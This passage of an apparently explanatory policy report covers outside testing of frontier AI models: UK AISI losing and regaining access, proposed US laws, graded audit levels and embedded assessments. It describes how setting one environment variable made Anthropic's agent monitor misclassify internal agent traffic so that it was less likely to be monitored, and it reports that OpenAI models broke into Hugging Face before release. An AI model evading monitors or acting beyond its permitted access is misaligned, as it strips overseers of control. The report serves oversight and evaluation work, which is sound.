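Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly asked both companies to confirm the request but had received no reply by publication (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In January the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told an MP that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

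#### Access restored

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

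*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI may have lost access for a longer or shorter period. At least 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

Help Net Security reports that in November AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. The Mythos 5.1 episode therefore looks more like an interruption than a permanent change. But AISI regained its access through diplomacy, and nothing made public since would stop the White House from repeating its request.

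### Voluntary or compulsory

The UK government defends voluntary testing by pointing to its results. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that close collaboration lets AISI and developers share information, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many vulnerabilities before release. A willing developer can also offer more than a law is likely to specify, such as helpful-only models or early access to a snapshot.

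The government has not ruled out a change of course. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that when an MP asked about compulsory pre-release testing in July 2025, a minister promised AI legislation but did not commit to that measure. A year later, Narayan again declined to rule out a law but noted that AISI already received the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement.

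Critics of voluntary testing saw that episode as confirmation of their view. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute that relies on developers volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing. In May, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had raised a different failure, objecting that AISI's pre-release work hadn't prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her complaint is partly about what AISI looks for, since a legal right to test models wouldn't have helped if the tests covered only weapons, hacking and loss of control.

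A British law would also have limited reach. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which might have covered Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, which wasn't for sale there. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model that British law required it to submit for testing, the company might delay its British launch rather than defy its own government. Legal requirements work best when the developer is the one resisting, but in September the main obstacle was reportedly the White House.

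#### The American positions

The Trump administration says it is working "hand-in-hand with American industry". The June order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to have an independent outside evaluator assess whether their controls work, and to have a board committee receive the findings. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

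The administration has been less hands-off than this in practice. The June export ban took two models away from their users, and by July the White House was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A developer can decline a voluntary review but has to consider what else the government might do.

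Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

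OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, described in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent serious risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

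Anthropic's draft would make it much harder for the government to stop a release than Gottheimer's bill would. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The draft would require outside review while protecting developers from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June. It would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

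Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, Charnock and colleagues report. Such an audit can expose a company that doesn't follow its own procedures, but it needn't involve testing a new model before release.

### Audits with graded assurance

A legal right to outside review doesn't settle how thorough the review should be. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts would use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. These auditors would examine the whole company, including how it secures its models, uses them internally and makes safety decisions.

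Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risk across the company. Levels 3 and 4 require still stronger evidence, and an auditor at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

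The levels would help readers interpret phrases like "independently tested", which could now mean three days of access to an interface or three months of access to company records. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, so it would probably belong near the bottom of the scale, regardless of the assessors' skill.

An audit would also state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. That suits companies that release a new model every few weeks better than an annual certificate does. To maintain quality, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors have an interest in the proposal, since they work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that might do the auditing. But something of the kind is needed,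 because the White House accord leaves each company free to choose its own evaluator and agree its own method.

### Assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues focus on embedded assessments as a way to get deeper evidence. In these assessments, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can then study how the company uses its models before release, when the models can already do harm. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face before they were released.

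METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads as it runs) made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No benchmark would have found it, because the flaw was in the company's software rather than the model.

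The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put together the data, and they requested and received a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

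In October METR published the results of a third exercise, in which one person from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR said they found more new vulnerabilities. By then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had committed his company to an ongoing access arrangement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his would give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

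Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They think evaluators should see what employees doing similar work see, and a company that refuses a request should give its reasons. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

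Developers have reason to hesitate before letting assessors in. An assessor may overhear trade secrets or later join a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period like the one-year limit on some US bank examiners. An assessor's notes could also end up in court. A US judge once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The evaluators' main constraint is staff. Few organisations can do this work, and anyone who spends three weeks inside one company can't test another model during that time.

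Better access could also increase the risk that assessors lose their independence. Assessors who work alongside a company's engineers for months may come to share their assumptions, and they will need those engineers' help again for later evaluations. Rotating between several evaluation groups might reduce this risk, but each new group would have to learn how the company's systems work.

Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors with inspectors in banking, nuclear power and meat production. But US law provides for those inspections, while METR enters an AI company by invitation. Charnock and colleagues suggest protections for developers, including an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. They also propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and go to a government agency only if those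 channels fail.
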